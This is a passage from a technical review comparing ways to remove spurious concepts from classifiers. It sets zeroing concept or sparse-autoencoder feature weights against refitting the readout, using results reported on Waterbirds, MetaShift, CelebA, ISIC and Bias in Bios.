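| Table: books → dog | 60.0 | 58.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 |
| Table: books → cat | 62.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
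| Car: dog → cat | 71.8 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 94.9 |
| Car: cat → dog | 62.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Cow: dog → cat | 77.8 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Keyboard: dog → cat | 62.0 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| Published average | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |

The ten results for zeroing average 67.7%, although the published average is 68.6%, so zeroing gained about two points. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one shift, cars with cats. Accuracy fell in three shifts, but judging by the figures, the test sets had only 36 to 50 pictures, so each fall amounts to one or two pictures. Rescaling did better, raising accuracy in eight shifts and lowering it in none.

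The last column shows results after Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned the readout on pictures from the test conditions, with the spurious concept still among its inputs. It therefore mostly measures the benefit of having the right data. They did not remove "dog" and refit on the old pictures, so the column does not show what refitting without the concept would achieve.

### Letting people choose the concepts

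In the study with 30 volunteers, each person edited classifiers for nine shifts. The classifiers used text concepts from CLIP, and the volunteers removed an average of 3.65 concepts from each. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the volunteers' choices with random removals and with a greedy search that used test accuracy to pick the most helpful removals. They also tested hybrid classifiers, which have a second branch that bypasses the concepts.

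| Accuracy on the shifted class, % | Unedited | Random removal | Volunteers | Greedy search | Fine-tuned on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0 | 60.4 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Hybrid | 64.2 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

Each of the 30 volunteers raised average accuracy across the nine shifts, and eight raised it in every shift. Their gain of about ten points is much larger than the gain from zeroing in the first experiment. One likely reason is that they removed several concepts at a time, which could have included proxies, but the concept list and the network also differed.

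In the hybrid classifiers for beds with dogs and keyboards with cats, the shifted class gained 11 and 27 points, respectively. The other four classes lost less than one point on average, as inferred from the published overall accuracies.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected editing to work less well in hybrids, because the second branch may still carry the spurious concept. The evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, zeroing with rescaling gained 9.3 points without the branch and 5.8 with it. But the gains were nearly equal in the individual results for zeroing alone (1.9 and 1.7 points) and in the volunteer study (9.9 and 9.4).

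### Zeroing and retraining compared directly

Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of concept classifier. Their Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model (Post-hoc CBM) uses text concepts from CLIP, such as "lake" and "hooked seabird beak". PIP-Net learns its own concepts, which a person can inspect as sets of similar image patches. They used Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the classifier separates cats from dogs and the spurious concept is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

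Enouen and Galhotra trained each classifier three times from different random starting points. Six computer science graduate students then marked the concepts they considered spurious, with two students editing each trained classifier. Enouen and Galhotra zeroed the marked concepts and compared the result with several kinds of retraining. For the Post-hoc CBM they refitted only the readout, but for PIP-Net they retrained the whole network, starting from its existing weights.

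The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. CBDebug, the paper's own method, combines reweighting and augmentation. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, penalises PIP-Net's extractor for responding to the unwanted patches.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
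| Zeroed | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Retrained on biased data | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – | – |
| Retrained with reweighting | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Retrained with augmentation | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

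For PIP-Net, zeroing did about two points better than retraining on the biased data, on both Waterbirds and MetaShift. That difference is no larger than the spread between runs, but retraining also barely improved on the original networks. For the Post-hoc CBM, zeroing cut worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on both datasets. Refitting on the biased data brought it to seven points above the original model's on Waterbirds, but only back to the original level on MetaShift. Reweighting the biased data before refitting helped far more on Waterbirds.

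Average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every PIP-Net experiment. For the Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, it was 63.5% originally, 61.2% after zeroing, 66.9% after plain refitting and 80.0% after refitting with reweighting. The original classifier was poor, so much of the improvement may come from repairing that weakness.

The students agreed much more on which PIP-Net concepts to remove (97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift) than on which text concepts to remove (51.4% and 44.8%). The lower agreement on text concepts may partly explain the large spread in the Post-hoc CBM results.

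Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5 mark the text concepts, which let them add CelebA and ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs with seven spurious features such as rulers and ink. For ISIC they report the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that a malignant lesion gets a higher score than a benign one (guessing gives 50). The other columns give worst-group accuracy.

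| Post-hoc CBM | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Zeroed | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Refitted on biased data | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Refitted with reweighting | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Refitted with augmentation | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
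| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

GPT-3.5 marked more concepts for removal than the students did. On Waterbirds, zeroing did worse with GPT-3.5's choices than with the students' (2.5% against 13.9%), while refitting did better (38.0% against 33.2%). Both differences would make sense if the longer list removed more of the classifier's evidence but left fewer proxies for refitting to use. On MetaShift, however, zeroing did better with GPT-3.5's choices and refitting did worse.

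### Why zeroing damaged one classifier and not the other

Enouen and Galhotra hypothesize that the number of concepts matters. The Post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30, so it may have relied on the background instead of useful bird concepts and had little left to use once the background was removed. PIP-Net used about 100 to 200, so losing a few may have harmed it less. The two classifiers also differ in their networks and in the kind of concept they use, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of concepts.

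Another possible cause is that zeroing leaves the intercept unchanged. On CelebA, zeroing lowered the Post-hoc CBM's average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, so a classifier that called almost everyone blond would have roughly this accuracy. One of the original classifier's main concepts for dark hair was "male face". CLIP activations generally do not average zero, so removing that concept would lower everyone's dark-hair score, including women's.

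If this explanation is right, replacing each removed activation with its average would repair some of the damage without retraining. Enouen and Galhotra did not test that, so zeroing may not have to do as much damage as their results show. Refitting corrects the intercept automatically.

### New background concepts after refitting

Refitting the Post-hoc CBM on the biased data introduced new background concepts. Before refitting on Waterbirds, "forest" and "tree" were among the five main concepts for landbirds. After refitting, Enouen and Galhotra found "bamboo" in that top five and "water" among the main concepts for waterbirds. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of a cat.

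The students could not easily have prevented this. They saw only the concepts the trained classifier used, which came from a much longer list that included many other places and objects. The penalty on absolute weights had set the weights of most concepts on the list to zero. Once the marked concepts were removed, refitting could give weight to background concepts that nobody had reviewed. A designer could review the whole list before refitting, or inspect the refitted weights and remove concepts again.

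After CBDebug, the five main concepts for each kind of bird all described the bird. On CelebA, though, the main concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house" as well as "dark color".

### Permutation weighting and augmentation

The training pictures have no background labels, so CBDebug uses the activations of the removed concepts as substitute labels to identify which pictures follow the spurious pattern. If a student marks "lake" and "forest" for removal, the activations of those two concepts describe the background of every training picture.

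The next step, *permutation weighting*, gives more weight to pictures whose background is unusual for their class. Let $v_i$ be the list of removed activations for picture $i$ and $y_i$ its label. The designer makes a second copy of the pairs $(y_i, v_i)$ and shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between label and background. A separate classifier then learns to estimate the probability $\eta(y_i,v_i)$ that a pair comes from the shuffled copy. The picture's weight is

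$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

If a combination is four times as common in the shuffled copy as in the original, $\eta$ is 0.8 and the weight is 4. If the estimates are accurate, the label is independent of the removed activations in the weighted training data. The method works with many continuous activations at once, whereas most group-based methods need each picture to belong to a definite group.

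The group counts in Waterbirds would determine the weights if the background labels were exact. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights their method produced from one user's choices.

| | Training pictures | Weight from exact labels | Average weight in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
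| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the raw data, water is behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds. Exact weights would make both figures 26%, but the study's weights bring them to about 61% and 12%. The remaining imbalance probably arises because the activations measure the background imperfectly, and it may be one reason why the Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed around 60% or below.

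Large weights on a few pictures also make training unstable, so CBDebug adds augmentation. It alters pictures with low weights, which tend to follow the spurious pattern, and keeps their labels. For example, it might add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. The probability of altering a picture falls from 1 at the lowest weight to 0 at the highest. Enouen and Galhotra square this probability in most experiments, so a picture with a weight halfway between has a 25% chance of being altered. For PIP-Net, they paste in patches that activate an unwanted concept. For the Post-hoc CBM, they blend the photograph (75%) with a generated picture of the concept (25%).

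Adding augmentation to reweighting helped PIP-Net on both datasets. It also helped the Post-hoc CBM on MetaShift and ISIC, but slightly lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Reweighting is therefore more important than augmentation for the Post-hoc CBM, at least when the original classifier depends heavily on the background.

Learning from Failure also reweights pictures, but without anyone identifying the spurious concepts. It infers which pictures are unusual from how training proceeds. With PIP-Net, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, slightly above zeroing and below CBDebug.

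### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

Balanced pictures avoid the need to estimate weights. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of ResNet-50 on balanced validation pictures, about 500 of them for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted to match the biased training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

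The new readout could still use all 2,048 unnamed features, but a penalty on absolute weights allowed training to drop the unneeded ones. Without that penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

These results are much better than those for the Post-hoc CBM, but the two are hard to compare because Kirichenko and colleagues trained their extractor on the bird pictures, while Enouen and Galhotra used a small set of text concepts and CLIP without further training.

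Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's score is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This gives some support to zeroing, because it suggests that a designer who knew which features represent the background could subtract their contribution. In Ahsan and colleagues' experiment with 25 labelled pictures per group, deleting background features worked better than retraining the last layer of ResNet-50.

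The success of refitting depends on what the extractor has learned. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting on balanced data.

| Extractor | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the task | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on the task only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

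Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, too few to learn good bird features from scratch. But an extractor pretrained on ImageNet doesn't need training pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues left all ducks in woods and landbirds on water out of the extractor's training, refitting on a balanced set still reached 89.9%.

Full retraining on the small balanced set did worse than refitting. Training every layer from scratch gave 35.6% on Waterbirds, and starting from ImageNet weights gave 89.3%. But refitting could not correct every bias. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, and ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of pictures where shape and texture conflicted. Refitting on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

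### Later tests of last-layer retraining

Much of the later work suggests that the gain comes more from balanced data than from refitting. LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even without group-balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that retraining helps because it uses images the extractor had not seen in training.

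They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, making the rare groups between 5% and 100% as large as the common ones. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and lowered it when the held-out set was worse balanced. This explains the earlier gain on Waterbirds, where the held-out pictures came from the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set.

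Hill and colleagues explain the success of automatic feature reweighting in the same way. This method refits on biased data but weights each picture in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$, where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original classifier gave the correct class and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma=4$, a picture with $\hat p_i=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $\hat p_i=0.9$. The original classifier tends to fail on ducks in woods, so the method balances the data without background labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns the weights instead, and uses them to retrain only the last layer because computing the required Hessian takes much less computation for one layer than for a whole network.

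Even with balanced data, refitting may leave some dependence on the spurious concept. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested refitting on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They balanced the validation and test sets by digitally adding patches to malignant pictures.

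| Accuracy, % | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report the rise from 64.4% to 85.8% as the worst group's gain. But benign lesions without a patch are the worst group after refitting, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%. The refitted readout is also more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one, in both classes. It may have learned to distinguish the added patches from the real ones, in which case it still uses the patch.

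Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of a picture activate individual features. Refitting had given a weight of zero to 96% of the features, including some that respond only to the patch. Some of the features it kept respond to the lesion in pictures without a patch but to the patch in pictures with one. Neither zeroing nor refitting can separate the two signals in such a feature. They show only a few examples and acknowledge that the activation maps may be inaccurate.

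Holstege and colleagues reduce dependence on spurious features without group labels or balanced data. They *whiten* the features before fitting the readout, transforming them so that all have the same variance and none are correlated. The penalty on squared weights then no longer favours directions in which the data vary most. In one artificial dataset, the spurious feature was five times as large as the intended one and agreed with the label 90% of the time. For data of this kind with more noise features than examples, their theorem implies that the spurious feature has about 2% of the intended feature's influence on the score.

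Whitening also improved last-layer retraining in some of their experiments. It can hurt when the number of features is close to the number of examples, because it magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances.

### Recent methods that zero without retraining

Two papers from 2026 report good results on Waterbirds from zeroing alone. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits CLIP's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a picture, into smaller components and labels each with concepts. Setting the background components to zero raised both overall and worst-group accuracy. It also worked better than an earlier method that removes whole heads, presumably because removing a whole head can also remove useful components.

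Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, replace the linear readout with two layers that combine concepts in pairs. Each unit in the first layer takes concept activations $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\sum_j a_j u_j+\sum_{j<l}\left(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\right),$$

where all the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Training tends to group related concepts in the same unit. To remove a concept, they zero every weight that involves it and multiply the remaining weights in the unit by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

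Kazmierczak and colleagues report that zeroing a concept's weight and rescaling the others performs about as well on standard tests of bias as methods that retrain or use group labels. Zeroing weights in the Post-hoc CBM had done far worse, and the rescaling may explain part of the difference. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.4 for webbed feet, 0.4 for a hooked beak and 0.2 for a lake, with no weights on pairs of concepts. If a picture has activations of 0.8 for feet and beak and 0.1 for the lake, the unit's output is 0.66. Zeroing the lake's weight alone lowers the output to 0.64, while zeroing and rescaling gives 0.8. With rescaling, the output remains an average of the kept concepts, so removing a concept does not automatically lower the output for every picture.

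However, the activations of the remaining concepts can still depend on the background. Kazmierczak and colleagues stress that CLIP gives related concepts similar activations. For example, they find that the activation for a cat's tail is high even when the picture shows only the cat's face. If "webbed feet" responds to a lake in the same way, deleting "lake" and rescaling would increase the weight on an activation that still depends on the background.

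## Results for language-model classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on a biased subset of *Bias in Bios*, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and then tested it on a balanced subset. The training labels don't show whether the designer wants to classify profession or gender. Waterbirds includes a few waterbirds on land, so its labels give some evidence that the background is not the intended rule.

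The test predictions were scored against both the profession and gender labels. For gender accuracy, "nurse" is treated as a guess of "woman" and "professor" as a guess of "man", so a classifier that ignores gender gets 50%. If gender accuracy is $G$ per cent, the classifier is $2(G-50)$ points more accurate on male professors and female nurses than on female professors and male nurses. The unedited classifier's gender accuracy was 87.4%, so the gap was about 75 points.

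### SHIFT

The classifier takes the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, near its last layer, averages it over the words of a biography and feeds the average into a linear readout. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the word embeddings and on several components of every layer. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), first looks for the features that matter to the classifier. The effect of feature $i$ on a biography $x$ with label $y$ is

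$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log p(y\mid x),$$

so a positive value means that setting the feature to zero makes the correct label less probable. Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow. They instead estimate all the effects from the slope of $m$ at ten points between each feature's actual value and zero.

This search found 67 features. For each one, a person then read the passages that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed. Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. The person removed one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more probable, but kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, the person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. An optional last step refits only the readout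 on the same biased biographies.

SHIFT differs slightly from zeroing weights in the readout because it removes features inside the language model. For example, removing a "she" feature at the embeddings may also prevent a later feature for biographies of women from activating.

The table gives accuracy on balanced data, in per cent.

| Pythia-70M | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
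| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Keyword concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features produced most of the improvement. Refitting added 4.6 points of profession accuracy and 13 points of worst-group accuracy. It did not make the classifier rely on gender again, even though gender perfectly predicted profession in the data used for refitting. But in the image experiments, refitting on biased data gave weight to new background concepts.

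In the next two rows, the features were chosen using balanced data with gender labels instead of human judgement. Profession accuracy was the same, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Single neurons did much worse, probably because the neurons that encode gender also encode profession.

The keyword classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a biography and 20 words such as "triage" and "tenure", none of which names a gender concept. It was still about 20 points less accurate on people who did not fit the stereotype, so its keyword activations must have carried some information about gender.

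### Specialised autoencoders

SHIFT can only remove features that the autoencoders have learned. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to improve those features by training the autoencoders further on relevant text. They retrieved 8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text from the language model's training data, using five biographies as the search query. They also tested a deliberately weakened autoencoder that kept only the first 4,096 of its 32,768 features.

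| Autoencoder | Edit | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| General | SHIFT, refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | SHIFT | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| Specialised | SHIFT, refitted | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| General, cut down | SHIFT | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| General, cut down | SHIFT, refitted | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut down | SHIFT | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
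| Specialised, cut down | SHIFT, refitted | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

With the specialised autoencoders, removal alone nearly matched refitting. However, some of the 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy may come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues chose features by their effect on gender accuracy in balanced data, and chose how many to remove by profession accuracy on a development set. Their figures for the general autoencoder are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement and no balanced data, so the two rows may differ in selection method as well as in autoencoder. After refitting, the specialised autoencoder's advantage in worst-group accuracy is only half a point.

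Refitting failed in only one case here, the cut-down general autoencoder. It lacked many gender features, so SHIFT could not remove them, and their signal stayed in the part of the activity that the autoencoder does not explain. Refitting left gender accuracy at 68.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy gap of about 38 points between people who fit the stereotype and people who do not.

### Zeroing features at the classifier's input

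Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, come closer to directly comparing zeroing with refitting. Their method, CircuitLasso, trains a linear classifier on the autoencoder features of a single layer, averaged over the words of each biography, with a penalty on absolute weights. A person inspects the features with the largest weights and marks those related to gender. The researchers then set the marked features to zero and keep the trained classifier unchanged, which has the same effect as zeroing those features' weights. For comparison, they also train a new linear classifier on the edited features, apparently using the same biased biographies.

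They ran this on Pythia-70M and on two larger models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters.

| | | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| | Zeroed | 90.5 | 50.1 | 75.8 |
| | Refitted | 94.2 | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| | Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 |
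| | Zeroed | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| | Refitted | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 |
| | Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| | Zeroed | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| | Refitted | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| | Trained on balanced data | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

On Pythia-70M, zeroing came within 2.5 points of the profession accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. On the Gemma models it was 14 to 18 points lower, and refitting eliminated the gap. Refitting also raised worst-group accuracy on Gemma-2-2B from 50.5% to 92.9%. The only sign that refitting brought back gender information is a 2.1-point rise in the gender score on Gemma-2-2B, and the table doesn't include the variation between runs needed to tell whether that rise is noise.

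Yin and colleagues describe their gender score as how well the classifier's representation predicts gender. This differs from comparing the classifier's predictions with gender labels, so the formula for the gap may not apply to their own rows. The target is 50 for both measures.

Refitting added little computing time. The figures below are in seconds and leave out the time a person spends reading features.

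| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, zeroed | 36.5 | 47.2 | 107.4 |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 61.9 | 72.5 | 125.2 |
| SHIFT | 257.6 | 371.2 | 908.4 |
| SHIFT, refitted | 356.3 | 476.8 | 1,056.0 |

CircuitLasso selected 41 to 59 features per model. Even at half a minute each, reading them would take 20 to 30 minutes, so the 18 to 25 seconds that refitting adds would hardly matter.

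### The spurious correlation removal score

Because the models start from different accuracies, raw gains are hard to compare. Karvonen and colleagues, who also introduced targeted probe perturbation, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders with a normalised score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The score is the share of the gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ that the removal closes. For zeroing on Pythia-70M, the score is (90.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.92.

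The original score covers only removal without retraining, but the same formula works for refitted classifiers. These values follow from the accuracies that Yin and colleagues report:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, zeroed | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| SHIFT, refitted | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

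The three Pythia baseline figures are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with a classifier trained on the model's ordinary activations, whereas CircuitLasso trains on autoencoder features. Its classifier may have started from a different accuracy, in which case 0.92 is only approximate.

The score also averages over groups. With worst-group accuracy instead, zeroing closes 77% of the gap on Pythia-70M, 53% on Gemma-2-2B and 69% on Gemma-2-9B. The models stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink.

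Karvonen and colleagues run the test without a person in two ways. They rank features by their effect on a separate gender probe, or they rank them by their effect on the biased classifier and have a language model filter out those related to the wanted concept. The scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the cheaper test without the language model gives similar results.

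Newer kinds of autoencoder also needed fewer removal sites. In Pythia-70M, removing gender features at the embeddings and in all the layers up to the classifier's input raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. Removing them only at the classifier's input reached 90% with a single TopK autoencoder, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active at a time. At least on this small model, zeroing features at the classifier's input can therefore work as well as removing them throughout the network.

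### Why refitting did not bring gender back

If an edit removes all gender information from the features, refitting on biased biographies works nearly as well as refitting on balanced ones, because only profession still predicts the label. These edits came close to that, which needs explaining.

One reason is that a few words carry most of the gender information in these biographies. The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tests this by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. Without using an autoencoder, the classifier reached a profession accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with refitting. On the later layer that SHIFT uses, the same deletion gave only 86.5%, so deleting words is not a complete substitute.

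They also repeated SHIFT but removed only the 10 embedding features from Marks and colleagues' set of 55. Profession accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, close to the results of removing all 55. Removing only the other features gave 84% and 58.5%. A biography without "she" and "Mrs" may have few equally strong signs of gender, whereas water in a photograph has many proxies.

The cut-down autoencoder in the study by Muhamed and colleagues is a contrasting case that also supports this explanation. When strong gender signals remained after the removal, refitting on the biased data did not get rid of them.

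The successful edits may have removed nearly all the information about gender, or only its strongest signs. Gender accuracy measures only what a classifier's predictions depend on, and names or mentions of women's organisations could still identify many women. The retrained classifier may have relied little on these signs because they predicted profession much less well than words about hospitals and universities. Professors and nurses are also easy to separate. With all 28 professions, refitting after LEACE brought back much of the gap between men and women, so the good results for two professions may not carry over to harder tasks on the same dataset.

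The LessWrong post concludes that the test is too simple, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A commenter adds that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever word deletion fails. But SHIFT can also reveal a spurious concept nobody had noticed, whereas a designer must already know about a concept to delete its words.

### Why zeroing alone did worse on the larger models

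The features kept on Gemma still contained enough information about profession, since a new linear classifier trained on them reached 95.1% and 96.9%. The loss must therefore have come from the weights that remained after zeroing. Leftover gender information cannot explain much of the loss, because the gender scores after zeroing were 50.7 and 50.3.

After SHIFT, the Gemma-2-2B classifier seems to put too many people, men and women alike, in the same profession. Its profession accuracy was 72.8%, its gender score 51.6 and its worst-group accuracy 43.7%. If the gender score compares predictions with gender labels, as in the original experiment, accuracy on female professors and male nurses must average 50 + 72.8 − 51.6 = 71.2%. One of these groups is therefore at 43.7% and the other at 98.7%.

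Zeroing a concept's weight leaves the intercept unchanged, which can push the classifier towards predicting one class for everything. This made the bird classifier label every bird a landbird when absent concepts were coded as 0. Similarly, if a "she" feature is active only for women, zeroing its weight would push the classifier towards calling everyone a professor. Gender accuracy would then be close to 50% even though many predictions of profession would be wrong.

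This explanation is a conjecture, since Yin and colleagues do not test a version in which only the intercept changes. Training while gender was available may instead have given the profession features the wrong weights relative to one another. A penalty on absolute weights makes this more likely, because it tends to keep a few strong predictors and set the other weights to zero. A designer could distinguish the two explanations by refitting the intercept alone and checking how much accuracy returns.

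The results do not show that model size itself causes the problem. Zeroing worked better on Gemma-2-9B than on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia autoencoders also have 64 features per internal dimension, compared with 8 for the Gemma autoencoders, and use a different activation function.

How much a classifier relies on the spurious concept, and so how much zeroing can help, also depends partly on choices unrelated to the concept, such as training batch size. Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. With large training batches, the Gemma classifier's gender accuracy on balanced data was below 55%. Smaller batches made it use both signals. Even then, they saw a large effect on Gemma only when they reversed the task, removing profession features to improve gender classification. For professors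 and nurses, this raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%.

### How reliably a feature isolates a concept

All these edits assume that a person can find features that represent the spurious concept and little else. Correlations in the autoencoder's training data make such features harder to find. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, found that most autoencoders explained more of the variance as the true features became more correlated. This fits earlier findings that autoencoders improve their reconstructions by mixing correlated features. Since "nurse" and "she" often occur together in ordinary text, a single feature could respond to both, and removing it would also remove some evidence about profession.

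A concept can also be spread over several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studied combinations of features that identify a class of photographs or a star rating in Yelp reviews. In very sparse autoencoders, requiring more features to be active at once usually made the identification worse, possibly because each feature covered a different part of the concept. Removing one "woman" feature from such an autoencoder could leave others in place, and refitting the classifier could then increase their weights.

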